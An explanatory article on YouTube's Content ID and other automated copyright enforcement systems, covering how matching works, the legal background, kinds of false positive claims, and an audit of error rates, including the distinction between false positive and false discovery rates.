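# False Positives in Automated Copyright Enforcement as a Case Study in Unaccountable AI Decisions

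## How automated copyright enforcement works

Automated copyright enforcement is the use of software to find copyrighted music, film and television in online uploads and act on what it finds. The largest such system is Content ID, which YouTube launched in 2007. It compares each upload with files that approved copyright owners have supplied. When it finds a match, it sends the owner the advertising money, blocks the video, or only records how many people watch, depending on what the owner chose in advance. Content ID made roughly 2.5 billion such decisions in 2025, according to *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026), an audit in which researchers uploaded music of known copyright status and recorded what happened. By the end of 2024, YouTube had paid copyright owners more than $12 billion through Content ID.

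Some of these decisions are wrong, and an uploader can lose a video or its income to a company with no right to either. People add more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, too much for staff to check by hand. YouTube's automated system has run for almost two decades, so there is now a long record of what happens when a machine decides first and people object afterwards. We can't judge who should answer for the errors without knowing who makes each decision, and the software makes fewer of them than one might expect.

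### One upload from start to finish

Suppose someone uploads an eight-minute wedding video. In the first half, the couple dance to a hit single the DJ is playing. In the second half, a cousin plays a different pop song on the piano. Recorded music usually involves at least two rights, one in the composition and one in the recording of a particular performance. A music publisher typically owns the composition right, and a record label typically owns the recording right. The cousin's performance therefore uses a publisher's composition but no label's recording.

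The process starts before a video is uploaded, when a claimant (the person or company in whose name a claim is made) gives YouTube a reference file, the audio or video that the system will compare with uploads. The claimant also states what the work is, in which countries it holds the rights, and what should happen to matching videos. A publisher that owns only a song's composition identifies a recording of the song and declares that it owns the composition.

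YouTube's software then reduces the file to a fingerprint, a compact summary that is much quicker to search than the file itself. *Do You See What I See?* (Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó, 2021) distinguishes two kinds. A cryptographic fingerprint changes if even one pixel of a picture changes, so it can confirm that a file is unaltered but can't identify a slightly altered copy. A perceptual fingerprint stays similar when the content stays similar. Music matching needs the perceptual kind because the DJ's single reaches the wedding video through loudspeakers, with guests talking over it, and because some uploaders shift the pitch of a song to avoid detection. Google engineers tested an algorithm of this type in 2007. Arnórsson and colleagues estimate from the results that it can detect about 90 per cent of degraded ten-second snippets and 99.7 per cent of full tracks.

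When the wedding video arrives, the software fingerprints it and searches the database. According to a Google patent, the system first looks for a recording match, meaning the same performance, and if it finds none, it looks for a melody match by comparing fingerprints of the tune. The music from the dance matches the label's recording. The cousin's playing is a new recording, so the first search should find nothing and the second should find the publisher's song. The system follows this order separately for each database entry, so one video can receive several claims at once. Publishers can also link their compositions to a label's recording and receive royalties from the label's match without making a separate claim.

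A match does not always become a claim. Claimants can set a minimum length or percentage for the match, as YouTube's *Best practices for references* explains, and can limit it to sound, picture or both. They can also send doubtful matches to a person for review. This review is mostly optional, but YouTube requires it for some material, such as "royalty free" music libraries, whose tracks appear legitimately in thousands of videos. Matches that meet the claimant's settings and are not sent for review become claims automatically. In the second half of 2023, YouTube counted about 1 billion automated claims and 3.7 million manual ones. Claimants mostly use manual claims for material the software has missed.

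The preset action now takes effect. It can vary by country, so the wedding video might carry advertisements in one country and be unavailable in another. Claimants choose to monetise in over 90 per cent of cases, so the video stays up and they receive the advertising money. YouTube's own rules sometimes override the claimant's choice. According to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*, a vertical video of between one and three minutes stays blocked while it has an active claim, even if the claimant only wanted to track it. The uploader receives an email and can accept or dispute the claim, mute or cut the claimed part, or replace the song.

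This sequence lacks several checks that people might expect. YouTube does not require anyone to enter the date a copyright expires. If the cousin had played a Chopin waltz and a claimant had registered it as the claimant's own composition, the melody match would have worked the same way, even though Chopin died in 1849 and copyright in a composition generally lasts until 70 years after the composer's death. An ordinary claim can also take effect without anyone checking whether the uploader has a licence or whether the law allows the use without one.

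YouTube's *Content eligible for Content ID* bars claimants from using public domain works as references and makes them responsible for avoiding incorrect claims. The company warns claimants about reference files that look invalid, and it can disable a file, release the claims that came from it, or end a claimant's access. These measures mostly deal with a bad reference after somebody has noticed it. Arnórsson and colleagues write that, in practice, the main way to correct an error is for the uploader to dispute the claim.

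### Claims, removal requests and strikes

A claim affects a video but usually not the uploader's channel. It exists only under YouTube's rules and its agreements with claimants. A removal request, or takedown notice, is a legal notice asking a platform to take content down. The sender must identify the copyrighted work and the material to be removed, state a good faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and declare under penalty of perjury that it is authorised to act for the owner.

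YouTube also automates much of this process. According to its *About copyright removal requests*, machine learning systems trained on human reviewers' past decisions handle a request when they can establish with high confidence that it contains the legally required information and does not look abusive. Human reviewers handle the rest. A request can be complete and show no signs of abuse even if the video does not infringe. If a request appears valid, YouTube removes the video at once, or after seven days if the sender chose a delay.

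The uploader's channel then receives a strike. Strikes expire after 90 days, and an uploader with a first strike must also complete "Copyright School", which consists of four multiple-choice questions. Under YouTube's *Copyright strike basics*, YouTube can respond to three active strikes by terminating the account and any linked channels, removing all the account's videos and barring the uploader from starting new channels. The uploader can answer a removal request with a counter notification, a formal legal reply. The claimant must then go to court to keep the video down.

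A Content ID claim never produces a strike by itself, but if the uploader disputes it, the claimant may respond with a removal request, which can lead to a strike. An uploader who is losing advertising money to a claim therefore has to consider the risk to the channel before disputing it.

### Why platforms built these systems

Removal requests and strikes come from American law. Section 512(c) of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), protects companies that store material for their users from owing damages for those users' infringements. To qualify for this protection, known as a safe harbour, a company must not know of the infringing material, or must remove it quickly on finding out. It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It must also act promptly on valid notices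 and have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. Companies may decline the safe harbour. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* describes responding to notices as voluntary, with protection from liability as the reward.

That bargain does not require a system like Content ID. Under Section 512(m), a platform can keep its protection without monitoring its service for infringement. YouTube went further under pressure from large copyright owners. In March 2007 the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion, and record labels threatened to sue too. Together with a related class action, the Viacom case concerned some 79,000 clips. YouTube launched Content ID that year, hoping to satisfy the owners without giving up open uploading.

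YouTube then largely won the argument in court. A trial judge ruled for it in 2010. On appeal, the Second Circuit agreed in *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012) that a platform loses the safe harbour only if it knows or is aware of specific infringements, not just of piracy on the site in general. It still sent the case back because a jury could have found that YouTube knew of specific infringing clips. The trial judge ruled for YouTube again, and the companies settled in March 2014. Content ID is therefore better understood as a commercial arrangement with big copyright owners than as something the American courts demanded.

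European law is more demanding. To avoid liability there, a platform such as YouTube must make best efforts to obtain licences, use state-of-the-art filtering, respond quickly to notices and prevent removed material from being uploaded again.

Legal pressure in the United States has recently eased. In March 2026, the Supreme Court decided in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* that an internet provider does not become liable for contributory infringement just by serving customers it knows are infringing. The provider must have encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). Justice Sotomayor objected that internet providers now have little reason to follow the safe harbour rules. The law firm Perkins Coie expects most companies to follow them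 anyway, as an extra layer of protection. Content ID seems fairly likely to continue either way, because it earns money for the copyright owners who use it, European legal duties remain, and a company that profits directly from infringement it could stop can still be liable under a separate doctrine that the Court did not review.

### Who can use which tool

Any copyright owner can send YouTube a removal request, but very few can use Content ID. YouTube published these figures for the second half of 2023, with access counted in December:

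| Tool | What it does | Users with access | Users who used it | Claims or removal requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | Requests removal of particular videos | Billions | 169,424 | 1,527,846 |
| Copyright Match Tool | Finds likely copies and leaves the owner to act | 3,100,335 | 98,503 | 2,222,304 |
| Enterprise web form | Requests removals in bulk | 8,511 | 2,064 | 3,390,191 |
| Content ID | Claims matching videos and applies a preset action | 7,791 | 4,511 | 1,016,137,305 |

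About 4,500 companies and organisations accounted for over 99 per cent of all copyright actions on YouTube. The numbers had barely changed by 2025, when 7,626 had access to Content ID and 4,454 used it. The Copyright Match Tool runs on the same matching technology, but its user reviews each match and decides whether to write to the uploader, request removal or do nothing.

YouTube says it restricts access to Content ID to prevent abuse. It reports that misuse of its public form for removal requests is very common, through malice or ignorance of copyright, and a false claimant could do far more damage with Content ID. It reserves the system for owners with exclusive rights to a large body of work that people often upload, and treats a history of valid removal requests as the main evidence that an applicant needs stronger tools and understands copyright. Smaller owners have complained to the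 US Copyright Office that this shuts them out.

Many rightsholders use Content ID indirectly, through a music distributor or rights-management firm that runs it for them in exchange for a fee or a share of the revenue. The name on a claim may therefore belong to a company that neither made nor owns the work. YouTube does not publish a list of who has access, which makes it harder for outsiders to trace where claims come from.

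### Systems on other platforms

Meta offers a similar tool, Rights Manager, for Facebook and Instagram, and TikTok also has a matching system. Arnórsson and colleagues describe both companies' systems as echoing Content ID's design. Platforms can also buy a matching service instead of building one. Audible Magic, a Californian company founded in 1999, sells audio and video identification to social networks, labels and studios.

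Google Search only links to material on other sites, so copyright owners and their agents send it lists of web addresses to remove from its results. In 2025 it processed more than five billion of these requests, or close to 10,000 a minute, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. One firm, Link-Busters, which works for major book publishers, sent over 3.2 billion of them. Google removed about 54 per cent of the addresses. Another 35 per cent were not in its index, and it put those on a list to keep them from appearing later. About 8 per cent were duplicates. Google took no action in roughly 3 per cent of cases, which include mistaken reports against sites such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. Google says little about how it handles the requests, but at this volume software must do most of the sending and processing.

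### In what sense this is an AI decision

Shenkman and colleagues divide the software that analyses images, audio and video into two broad types. Matching models check whether content is the same as, or close enough to, something already in a database. Predictive models learn from examples and then classify new content, for instance by whether a photograph contains nudity. Content ID is chiefly a matching model with a preset rule attached. Its melody search has to allow looser matches than its recording search, because it must recognise a tune across different performances, but it still compares an upload with a known work.

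For the uploader, this is still a machine's decision, because the wedding video can be blocked or its revenue redirected without anyone looking at it. But the software does not work out who is entitled to what. It relies on rights information from the claimant, who may have entered it years before the wedding. If that information was wrong, the software can match the music perfectly and still produce a wrong claim.

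The review of removal requests is closer to what people now usually mean by AI, because a trained model predicts whether a request is valid. Removal requests made up about 0.7 per cent of the copyright actions on YouTube in the second half of 2023.

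## What counts as a false positive

A false positive is a claim against, or removal of, content that the law or the platform's rules permit. In *Copyright False Positives* (2013), the legal scholars Ben Depoorter and Robert Kirk Walker use a purely legal definition, which counts any enforcement action against a use that does not infringe, whether a software match, a lawyer's letter or a lawsuit. They argue that these errors harm people beyond the accused because they distort the market for licences, erode free speech and the public domain, and make people less willing to respect copyright.

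*The Dilemma of False Positives* (Lester and Pachamanova, 2017) defines the term more narrowly, as lawful music that a system wrongly blocks. This definition would leave out most Content ID claims, since claimants usually keep the video up and take its advertising money. The platform's rules also matter, because they forbid some claims that the law might allow. For example, Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded recordings released under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse a work on stated conditions. Those recordings may still be in copyright, but YouTube bars them from Content ID, so the researchers counted every claim against them as an error.

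A copyright claim can go wrong in five ways. The software can identify the wrong work. It can identify the right work when the claimant has no valid right to it, when the uploader has permission, or when the law allows the use without permission. The claim can also be correct but have disproportionate consequences. Better matching would fix only the first of these errors, which is why, as Lester and Pachamanova point out, a company can advertise near-perfect detection while its system still produces false positives.

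### The wrong work

In 2018, five rightsholders had claims on a YouTube video of 50 hours of rain, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube's Copyright Protection System is a Total Mess, Can it Be Fixed?*. The same year, the Australian musician Sebastian Tomczak received five claims on a ten-hour video of white noise. The claimants, who included publishers of white noise for sleep therapy, wanted the video's advertising revenue. Google confirmed to the BBC that white noise is too indistinct for its algorithms to match accurately (BBC's *White noise video on YouTube hit by five copyright claims*).

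White noise is random, so two stretches of it sound alike even though they differ in every detail. Content ID's fingerprints ignore small differences, but those are all that distinguish one recording of noise or rain from another. A perfect matcher would not match two independent recordings of rain, but it would still detect a copy of either one.

People disagree about whether anyone can own white noise. Iain Connor, an intellectual property lawyer, told the BBC that whoever first records some noise owns the copyright in that recording. Techdirt's *White Noise On YouTube Gets FIVE Separate Copyright Claims* argues that copyright covers only creative works, so white noise doesn't qualify. Even if Connor is right, owning one recording of noise doesn't give anyone rights to someone else's, so the claims against Tomczak look wrong either way, unless he had copied the claimants' recordings.

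In an even clearer case, a YouTuber called SmellyOctopus tested his microphone in a private nine-minute stream in January 2019. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported in *The Mistake So Bad* that Content ID matched 30 seconds of his own voice to material from the music distributor CD Baby. YouTube said publicly that its match system "really blew it".

Classical music is harder because the software often identifies the piece correctly but the recording wrongly. The lawyer Krista Cox recounts in Above the Law that the pianist James Rhodes posted a video of himself playing Bach on Facebook, and Sony claimed 47 seconds of it. Bach's music is long out of copyright, but a label can still own a particular recording of it, and two pianists playing from the same score can sound very similar. Berkowitz (2022) writes in *Classical Musicians v. Copyright Bots* that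 these systems treat anything resembling a copyrighted recording as identical to it. Arnórsson and colleagues found that Content ID usually recognises the composition but tends to mistake a new recording for one already in its database. It might, for instance, label a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as a different artist's 2010 recording.

A perfect matcher would have identified the piece as Bach and Rhodes's recording as new, which would have prevented a claim based on Sony's recording.

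### No valid right

In April 2019, the US Justice Department published Special Counsel Robert Mueller's report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Works by federal employees have no copyright under American law, and many people uploaded the report to the document-sharing site Scribd. A major publisher released it as a book that afternoon. Scribd's BookID system, which compares uploads with samples from publishers, then treated the report as the publisher's property (Gizmodo's *Scribd's Copyright Robocops Are Automatically Taking Down the Mueller Report*). Scribd removed 32 copies and later reinstated them all, according to Techdirt's *Scribd's Takedown Of The Public Domain Mueller Report*.

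A perfect matcher would have flagged the same 32 copies, because their text was in the book. The error came from the reference file, which contained more than the publisher owned. A publisher can own an introduction or commentary that it adds to a government report, but not the report itself. Scribd itself warned on its help page, which EFF quotes in *The Mueller Report Can't Be Copyrighted, Is Flagged by Copyright Bots Anyway*, that reference samples may include long excerpts of classic literature, religious texts and government publications.

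NASA had the same problem in 2012. News broadcasters used its footage of a Mars landing in their programmes and supplied the programmes to Content ID, which then flagged NASA's video on NASA's own channel. In Above the Law, Cox describes these databases as running on an honour system. Some claimants exploit that, but an honest broadcaster can cause the same error by submitting a whole programme.

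A right can also have expired, or be valid in one country but not another. The German music professor Ulrich Kaiser received a claim on a recording first published in 1962, which was out of copyright in Germany (TorrentFreak's *YouTube's Content-ID Flags Music Prof's Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads*). Shostakovich's First Symphony, published in 1927, is now free to use in the United States but stays in copyright in the European Union until 2045. A publisher's claim to the composition can therefore be correct in France but wrong in the United States, even for the same video and match.

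Perfect matching would not help here either, because the answer depends on dates and legal records that can be hard to establish. The American copyright status of an early twentieth-century work can depend on where and when it first appeared and whether anyone renewed the registration. Arnórsson and colleagues used a public archive of scores and GPT-5 with web search to approximate the American copyright status of hundreds of compositions. They wrote that a true determination is typically a job for highly paid copyright lawyers.

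### A use the owner allowed

Beat Saber is a virtual reality game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. In April 2019, the actress Brie Larson played it on *The Tonight Show Starring Jimmy Fallon*, which uploaded the segment to YouTube. When players then posted footage of the same levels, Content ID treated it as footage from the show. The game's developers wanted players to share such videos, according to Techdirt's *YouTube Copyright Filters Suck*.

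The claims were wrong because the programme owned its broadcast but not the game footage in it, and because the owners of that footage had given players permission. A perfect matcher would still have found a match wherever a player's screen looked the same as Larson's. Checking which video came first would not have solved the problem, since many players uploaded theirs after the broadcast.

To avoid this error, a system needs a record of who has permission. Content ID has a partial one, because claimants can exempt chosen channels from their claims, but only the claimant can grant the exemption. The developers of Beat Saber switched off Content ID for their own track, but this did not affect claims made in the programme's name, so they had to contact Fallon's team.

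Music software produces a less visible version of the same problem. Apple's GarageBand comes with a library of loops, or short recorded segments, which its licence lets customers use in commercial songs. Lester and Pachamanova imagine a songwriter, Elaine, who builds a track on a drum loop that another songwriter has already used. Matching software can correctly find the same drums in both songs, although each songwriter had Apple's permission and neither has an exclusive right to the loop. YouTube tells claimants to keep production loops out of their reference files, but it relies on them to do so.

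### A use the law allows without permission

In May 2019, the Engelberg Center at New York University's law school held a panel on how to prove in court that one song copies another. The speakers were the opposing musical experts from the lawsuit over "Blurred Lines", in which Marvin Gaye's estate accused Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams of copying a Gaye song. They played short clips, some reduced to single musical elements, and explained their analysis. Content ID matched the songs, and one of the music companies blocked the video of the panel.

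The Center argued that this was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much of it the new work takes, and the effect on the original's market. European law has specific exceptions for purposes such as quotation, criticism and parody. Playing a few seconds of a song to explain how it works has a strong claim to protection under either system. Universal Music Group nevertheless rejected the Center's dispute. The software had made no technical error, since a perfect matcher would also have identified every song on the recording.

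Critics of filters often generalise from cases like this to the claim that filters cannot judge fair use. The argument has four steps:

1. A matching filter decides by comparing the upload with a reference file.
2. Whether a use is fair also depends on things outside that comparison, such as its purpose and its effect on the market.
3. Two uploads can therefore contain the same clip, at the same length, when only one of them is fair.
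4. A filter that looks only at the match must treat the two alike, so it will be wrong about one of them.

The first step describes Content ID's ordinary claims well, apart from any that a person reviews first. The second is settled law in the United States, where courts decide fair use case by case. The third follows, since the same twenty seconds of "Blurred Lines" might be fair in the panel video and infringing as the soundtrack to a hotel advertisement. The argument therefore succeeds against software that only matches, but it doesn't show that no software could ever assess a video's purpose. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) states more carefully that filters cannot currently take copyright exceptions into account in a meaningful way.

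Most uploads raise no question of fair use. Someone who uploads a whole album, for example, is not quoting it. This affects how much the problem matters, because a system can be useful even if it handles unusual cases badly. But if even one in a thousand of the 2.5 billion claims made in 2025 involved a fair use, that would be 2.5 million claims.

The number of such claims may also understate the filter's effect, because people change or abandon videos to avoid claims. EFF argues in a white paper on Content ID that YouTube's filter has in practice replaced fair use with the company's own rules, and that music criticism that includes the songs it discusses has become rare. EFF campaigns against filters, and videos that people decided not to make are hard to count. Still, if the filter discourages fair uses, their rarity on YouTube is weak evidence that it does little harm.

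Claimants can also set a minimum match length so that brief quotations pass. Grosse Ruse-Khan (2020), in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*, reports that YouTube's default appeared to be around 30 seconds, but that claimants could lower it. A minimum length would spare some fair uses, but length is only part of one factor in the American fair use test and can be a poor substitute for the rest. In 2020, an American appeals court found a 37-second sample in a seven-minute song to be fair use, yet a 30-second threshold would catch it. The same threshold would miss a two-second sample, which the European Union's highest court held in 2019 can require the record producer's permission, unless it is unrecognisable or an exception such as quotation applies.

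The best defence of filters is that they may make platforms more hospitable to some kinds of user content. Sag (2017) makes this point in *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law*, while accepting that automated enforcement may burden fair use. A record label that can earn money from a fan's video has less reason to demand its removal. This helps a fan whose video infringes much more than a critic whose video is lawful, because the label had no right to demand removal of the critic's video.

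### A penalty out of proportion

Suppose a 15-minute video infringes copyright by including one minute of a pop song in the background. The match is correct, the claimant owns the song, and the uploader has no licence. The claimant can still take all of the video's advertising revenue, including whatever the other 14 minutes earned. Even perfect matching would not change this result, because it comes from YouTube's rules on dividing the money.

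Grosse Ruse-Khan, who gives this example, argues that the debate about filters has focused too much on blocking. Most claimants monetise videos rather than block them, so the usual harm is lost income. He suggests that giving the claimant everything may amount to unjust enrichment, the legal term for keeping a gain at someone else's expense without a proper basis. YouTube shares the revenue from claimed videos, so it also has a financial reason to prefer monetisation. Grosse Ruse-Khan worries that European law could miss the problem because its protections for quotation and parody focus on keeping videos available, and monetised videos stay available.

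He accepts that monetisation can work like an automatic licence, and that for an infringing video this is friendlier than removal. He objects that nobody first checks whether the video infringes, and that the song may have little to do with why people watch it. This seems to describe the usual outcome correctly, but the size of the loss varies widely. Tomczak told the BBC that the claims on his white noise would not affect him much, and SmellyOctopus's microphone test had no income to lose. For someone who makes a living from videos, one claim on a popular upload could be expensive. Blocking is also still serious when a video is meant to inform people, as with the law school panel.

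In 2019, YouTube acknowledged that manual claims on very short music clips felt "particularly unfair" because they transferred all the revenue however little music the video contained (YouTube's *Updates to our manual Content ID claiming policies*). It banned claimants from using manual claims to monetise very short or unintentional uses, but the ban did not cover automated claims. Claimants could also still use manual claims to block the video or stop anyone from earning money on it, and YouTube warned that blocking might increase in the near term.

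The definition of a false positive is slightly awkward because YouTube's rules treat manual and automated claims differently. If a claimant manually claims the revenue from a video over three seconds of a song playing in a shop, the claim breaks the rules and is a false positive even if the clip infringes. The same claim made automatically by the software breaks no rule, so a count of false positives would leave it out, even though the uploader loses the same money.

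### Why a released claim may have been correct

Claimants withdraw some claims because they were mistaken. CD Baby dropped its claim to SmellyOctopus's voice as soon as it saw the dispute, and YouTube confirmed that the match was wrong. But claimants also withdraw claims for reasons unrelated to whether they were right, so a withdrawal isn't always an admission of error. A record label might decide that a fan's video is good publicity, or that the revenue isn't worth an employee's time.

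Many claims end because the claimant does nothing. YouTube gives claimants 30 days to answer a dispute, and the claim lapses if they don't. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small study by Berkowitz (2023) that followed 29 disputed claims. Claimants explicitly approved eight of the disputes, and the other 21 claims expired. An uploader might use a whole song without permission and dispute the claim because he bought the CD. If the claimant misses the deadline, the uploader wins, even though buying the CD doesn't give him the right to publish the song.

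A claimant's refusal to release a claim also proves little about whether the claim was correct. Sony rejected Rhodes's objection and released the claim only after he complained on Twitter. The Engelberg Center did not take its dispute to YouTube's next stage because it could not find out whether losing on several songs in one video would count as several strikes and endanger the law school's whole channel. It contacted YouTube privately instead, and some weeks later it learned that the claims were gone, with no explanation.

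Some errors can be confirmed without asking the claimant. Anyone can look up when Bach died or check that federal employees wrote the Mueller report. Licences are harder to check because the evidence may be in a private contract. Often only a court can say definitively whether a use is fair, and no court ruled on the panel video.

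## How often automated claims are wrong

Measuring how often Content ID makes mistakes requires knowing whether each upload should have been claimed. YouTube's published counts of claims and disputes don't show this, because people sometimes dispute correct claims and accept wrong ones. The audit by Arnórsson and colleagues provides the best evidence because they knew the right answers in advance.

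*Out of Tune?*, by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, reports that Content ID claimed 45 per cent of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45 per cent of those it should have claimed. The main results became public in 2025, but the full paper is a July 2026 draft still marked preliminary, so its finer details may change.

### How the audit worked

The researchers made 15,740 videos, each with a blank screen and a piece of music, and uploaded them privately to YouTube, where Content ID scans private videos too. They captured the data that YouTube sent to their browser. This data showed who made each claim, which right the claimant asserted and where the claim applied. It also confirmed that Content ID had finished checking a video, so they could avoid mistaking an unscanned video for one that had passed.

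To test whether Content ID catches the music it should, researchers uploaded 30-second extracts from 4,000 commercial recordings. They drew the recordings from about 907,000 Spotify tracks in 6,201 genres and deliberately included obscure tracks as well as hits. They treated all 4,000 as copyrighted, so a perfect system with a complete database would have claimed every one.

To test whether Content ID wrongly claims other music, they uploaded 790 Creative Commons recordings of out-of-copyright classical works. YouTube's rules bar anyone from claiming these recordings. Almost half came from the concert series of the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. Others included Bach recordings by the pianist Kimiko Ishizaka and piano pieces that Bernd Krueger had produced with music notation software.

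The researchers also tested whether claims were limited to countries where a work was still in copyright. They used recordings of 630 compositions by 22 composers of the early twentieth century, including Shostakovich. All the compositions were still in copyright in the European Union, but about 40 per cent had entered the public domain in the United States.

### What the audit found

Content ID was very good at naming commercial music. It claimed 2,186 of the 4,000 recordings, and 97.9 per cent of those claims named the right work. Comparing titles and artists confirmed 1,989 claims. GPT-5.4, using web search, judged 45 of the other 197 wrong. The researchers could see only the label on each claim, not the reference file behind it, so some of the 45 may be correct matches to files that claimants had labelled badly.

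The error rate was much higher for the classical recordings. Content ID claimed 359 of the 790, or 45.4 per cent, when it should have claimed none. These videos received 417 claims in total, because several companies can claim the same piece and a long work can match several tracks. The composition was correctly identified in 386 of the claims, but the recording was wrong in all of them.

Bechtold and colleagues attributed these errors to "copyright trolls" in the 2025 abstract, while the 2026 draft puts more weight on incomplete and unchecked rights information. Both explanations fit the 122 claims to compositions, all of which were out of copyright, but they fit the other 295 claims, which were to recordings, less well. Many of those probably arose because the software confused the museum's performance with a similar one that a record label did own. A claimant who registered someone else's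 recording under a false name could produce the same pattern, so the claim type alone doesn't show how many were honest mistakes. Still, seven in ten of the false claims were to recordings, and it seems too generous to describe the matching technology as accurate and blame only the data.

In 402 of the 417 cases, the claimant had chosen to collect the advertising money, and only 11 claims blocked anything.

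The test of national borders took more work because the system searches for a matching recording first, so an ordinary upload might reveal only the record label's claim. When that happened, the researchers removed the high frequencies, shifted the pitch and uploaded the music again, up to six times. This often disguised the recording well enough for a claim to the composition to appear. The researchers then checked which countries each of these claims covered.

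Of 641 claims to works in the American public domain, 315 (49 per cent) applied in the United States, compared with 62 per cent of claims to works still protected there. Much of this gap came from differences between composers. Among works by the same composer, a claim was only 6 to 10 percentage points more likely to cover the United States if the work was still protected there. The researchers conclude that claimants seem to set the countries for a composer's whole catalogue without checking each piece.

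The researchers could only approximate each work's status in the United States, but their three methods gave very similar results. The 49 per cent is a share of claims, not of uploads. The analysis covers only works that received a composition claim somewhere, so it can't measure how often Content ID claims such works.

### How far the 45 per cent figure reaches

The 45 per cent rate for wrongful claims applies to old classical music, not to everything on YouTube. Classical music is probably close to the worst case, because a new performance of a Beethoven sonata closely resembles many recordings in the database, while a new song by an unknown band usually resembles none. The audit did not include original songs, speech or birdsong, which Content ID may well claim much less often. Many of the museum's recordings were also complete works with several movements, which gave the software more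 chances to find a match.

The audit also misses some errors. It covered only music, although Content ID matches pictures too. The researchers deliberately left out fair use and did not test uploaders who had a licence, so these figures do not include mistaken claims against fair use or licensed uploads.

The uploads also had clean sound, a blank screen and no one talking, which could make them easier to match than real videos. The researchers uploaded the classical recordings in October and November 2023, and YouTube may have changed its system since then.

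### Two different error rates

The audit found a false positive rate of 45 per cent, meaning that Content ID claimed 45 per cent of the uploads it should have left alone. This does not show that nearly half of all Content ID claims are wrong. The share of claims that are wrong is the false discovery rate, which can be very different from the false positive rate if most of the music that people upload is protected.

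Imagine 10,000 uploads, each containing one piece of music. Some are recordings that nobody may claim, like the classical ones in the audit, and the rest are unlicensed copies of protected recordings. Suppose Content ID treats both kinds as it did in the audit, claiming 45.4 per cent of the first and 54.65 per cent of the second. The results then depend on the mix:

| | If 2% are never claimable | If 10% are never claimable |
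|---|---|---|
| Never-claimable uploads | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong claims on them | 91 | 454 |
| Protected uploads | 9,800 | 9,000 |
| Claims on them | 5,356 | 4,919 |
| All claims | 5,447 | 5,373 |
| Share of claims that are wrong | 1.7% | 8.5% |

The general formula is short. Let *q* be the share of uploads that nobody may claim, *f* the false positive rate, and *t* the share of protected uploads that Content ID claims. Then:

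false discovery rate = *qf* ÷ (*qf* + (1 − *q*)*t*)

The same system can therefore have a false positive rate of 45 per cent and a false discovery rate under 2 per cent. Quoting either number alone can mislead people, even if the number is accurate.

The 2 and 10 per cent are illustrations, because the audit did not measure what mix of music people upload. The table counts every claim on a protected recording as correct, but 2.1 per cent of those claims in the audit named the wrong work. Counting them as errors raises the two results to about 3.7 and 10.3 per cent. Real uploads also include licensed and fair uses of protected music, which would raise the rates further. But people mostly upload popular songs, which Content ID catches more reliably than the average track in the audit. If it caught 90 per cent of protected uploads, the original results would fall to about 1.0 and 5.3 per cent.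 They would fall further if many of the never-claimable uploads were harder to mistake for protected recordings than classical performances are.

Most Content ID claims therefore probably identify music that is in the video and is protected. This is an important point in the system's favour, and critics who quote only the 45 per cent figure omit it. Even so, if 1.7 per cent of the 2.5 billion claims made in 2025 were wrong, that would be more than 40 million wrong claims.

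Those errors would affect some uploaders more than others. At the audit's false positive rate, a pianist who posts 20 recordings of Bach and Chopin would receive claims on about nine of them, even though the system is usually right about pop songs.

### What earlier researchers measured

Before this audit, the main empirical studies looked at removals, which are easier to observe from outside because a video or search result disappears. A claim that only redirects advertising money leaves no obvious trace.

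*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), the most careful of these studies, drew on more than 108 million removal requests from May to October 2013, obtained from Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices. Of these requests, 99.8 per cent asked Google to remove links from its web search results. Requests to YouTube were missing because Google did not share them with the archive. The researchers and a team of law students checked a random sample of 1,826 requests by hand, comparing each page that still existed with the work that the sender said it infringed.

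In 4.2 per cent of cases, the page clearly did not contain the work. One music industry request, for example, targeted the film *House of Usher* instead of a song by the singer Usher. If the sample was typical, senders made about 4.5 million mistakes of this kind in six months. Some senders also failed to keep their software up to date. The file-sharing site Megaupload closed in January 2012, but some companies were still asking Google to remove links to it well into 2014.

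The researchers also found that 28.4 per cent of the requests raised questions about their validity. Over 15 per cent of all requests did not clearly identify the work or the allegedly infringing material, and 7.3 per cent involved a possible fair use. Another 2.3 per cent complained about something other than copyright, such as a trademark. The researchers meant only that a person should have looked at the questionable requests more closely, not that they were all invalid.

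Their numbers may still be too low. In 26 per cent of cases the reviewers could not examine the material, often because it had already gone, and they assumed that the request was valid unless something else suggested otherwise. Google had also withheld some of the requests that it rejected. (Google helped pay for the study, but the authors state that neither of their funders reviewed the methods or results before publication.)

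The 4.2 per cent is a false discovery rate because it is a share of the requests sent, so we should compare it with the 1.7 or 8.5 per cent in the example above, not with the audit's 45 per cent. The closest figure in the audit is the 2.1 per cent of claims on commercial recordings that named the wrong work. Even that comparison is rough, because searching file-sharing sites for keywords is a much cruder method than matching audio fingerprints.

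Urban and colleagues also examined 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, most of them sent by individuals and small businesses, apparently without automation. About 70 per cent raised serious questions, but one person had sent more than half of the sample, and none of that person's requests were about copyright. Without those requests, the share was 36.8 per cent, still higher than the 28.4 per cent for automated requests. Karaganis said in TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* that people make even more mistakes than software on average, but that automation is a problem because its scale makes meaningful human review difficult or impossible. Google was acting on 97.5 per cent of requests at the time, so it must have granted most of the questionable ones.

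This is a good reason not to assume that human claimants would do better than Content ID. But the comparison isn't quite fair to the humans, because the automated senders mostly targeted file-sharing sites, where a large share of the material infringes, while the individuals complained about blogs, personal websites and social media. It is harder to decide whether a blogger may use a photograph than whether a pirate site may offer a new film.

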